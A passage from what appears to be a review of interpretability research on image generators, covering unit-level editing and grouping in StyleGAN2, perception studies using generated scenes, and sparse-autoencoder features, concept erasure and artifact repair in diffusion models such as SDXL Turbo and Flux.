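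Wu and colleagues also took pictures that shared an attribute, such as grey hair, and looked for style parameters whose values were consistently unusual in those pictures. Ten to thirty examples were typically enough. For 16 of the 26 attributes, they found at least one parameter that controlled only that attribute. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", involve many features at once, and no single parameter controlled them cleanly.

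They compared editing single channels with two methods that edit pictures along learned directions, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. For the same amount of change in gender, grey hair or lipstick, the single channels changed other attributes less. InterFaceGAN's lipstick direction sometimes turned the face into a different person's. The result favors single channels, but the learned directions belonged to an earlier stage of the generator, where each number affects many channels. A fairer test would compare single channels with learned mixtures of the same channels.

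To edit a real photograph, researchers first have to find settings that reproduce it. Adjusting all the style parameters freely gives the closest copy, but edits to that copy tend to look unnatural. Wu and colleagues reached a reasonable compromise by training a network to estimate the settings and then refining the estimate in a few steps.

### Bending groups of units

In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) also worked with StyleGAN2, but they write that changing one unit does not normally produce a meaningful result, because other units can perform the same function. The two findings are not hard to reconcile, because Wu and colleagues searched for the channels with clear local effects, and even in the face generator 69% of the channels did not qualify.

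Broad and colleagues grouped units whose activation maps have similar shapes, without using any labels. This sorted a layer of 512 units into five groups. They then altered a whole group at once by switching it off, multiplying its maps by a number, rotating or shrinking the maps, or thickening their active areas. Thickening one group's maps gave a face a larger nose. Switching off another group removed the eyes, and the generator filled the gap with skin.

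Broad and colleagues switched off one group of units in a church generator, and the picture barely changed. When they multiplied the group's activations by five, the trees disappeared and the church behind them became visible. They conclude that ablation alone can't reveal what units do. That is a fair criticism of ablation, but the example doesn't show that the group normally removes trees. Activations five times their usual size may overwhelm the signals that produce trees.

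Artists sometimes want unnatural results. The video *Disembodied Gaze* was made by switching off every group in a layer except the one that draws eyes, which leaves realistic eyes in a field of skin and hair. The method also works on sound, because it needs no labelled concepts. In a network trained on music, one group controlled the sharp onsets of notes and drumbeats.

### Generated scenes in perception experiments

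Psychologists have used the dissected generators to produce imperfect pictures for experiments. In *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, Kallmayer and Võ (2024) mixed 150 indoor scenes from five of these generators with 150 photographs. Participants saw each picture for either 50 or 500 milliseconds and said whether it was real. Their AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.60 at 50 milliseconds and 0.92 at 500.

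People rated scenes as more realistic if they contained "anchor" objects, though anchors accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Anchors are usually large, fixed objects, such as a sink, that predict where smaller objects will be. Objects typical of one kind of room helped people name the room but did not make it look more real.

Kallmayer and Võ used random pictures and did not edit any units, so scenes with and without anchors also differed in other ways. Switching object units on and off would allow a stronger test, since people could judge the same room with and without its sink. But some large objects, such as conference room tables, are hard to remove this way.

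### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. The same network runs at every step, so a unit has a different activation map each time. Many of these networks are transformers or contain transformer blocks.

Researchers in this field now mostly use features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Each feature is a direction in a layer's activations. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), the use of network dissection on diffusion models "remains unexplored", and there still seems to be no published study that scores all of a diffusion model's units against labelled masks.

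Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, whose co-authors include David Bau, did this for SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one to four steps. They learned 5,120 features for each of four transformer blocks. Their program SAEPaint works much like the earlier painting tool, but a stroke adds one learned direction instead of switching on 20 units:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

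To compare features with single units, the researchers generated pictures from pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cute pig" and "a cute bunny". They then copied part of the model's internal activity for the pig picture into its activity for the bunny picture. Learned features allowed finer control over the mixture than single units did, even though each block has 51,200 units. The features describe the output of a whole block, while the units belong to ten layers inside it, so some of the advantage could come from where the researchers intervened.

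Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, compared single units with learned features in Flux, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. An AI model described what the images that most strongly activated each unit or feature had in common, then judged whether other images fitted the description. Single units generally scored lower than learned features, but a few scored extremely high. Those units were active on connected areas of the picture with a fixed meaning, so probably only a few units in diffusion models would do well in a dissection.

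The effects of learned features also depend on context. In Flux, a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for one like "A person", much as activating door units has no effect in the sky of an image. Subtracting a feature could only remove small details.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from SDXL Turbo, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses them to suppress harmful content at different depths of a network. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, offers several other kinds of learned edit. The method closest to ablation, from *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), erases a concept by deleting individual weights. This method works best in the feed-forward layers, because deleting weights elsewhere also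 damages other concepts.

Repairing artifacts no longer involves units either. At every generation step, *DIAMOND* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) estimates the finished picture and uses a detector to mark its faulty pixels. It then adjusts the unfinished picture in the direction that most reduces the marked area. The detector comes from *DiffDoctor* (2025) and covers faults such as distorted hands, extra limbs and garbled words.

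The researchers tested the correction on pictures that all had artifacts. Afterward, 10% of one Flux model's pictures of words still had them, as did 66% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of people. These figures are probably too low if the researchers counted the remaining artifacts with the same detector that guided the correction, because the correction can change a picture enough to pass the detector without fixing it.
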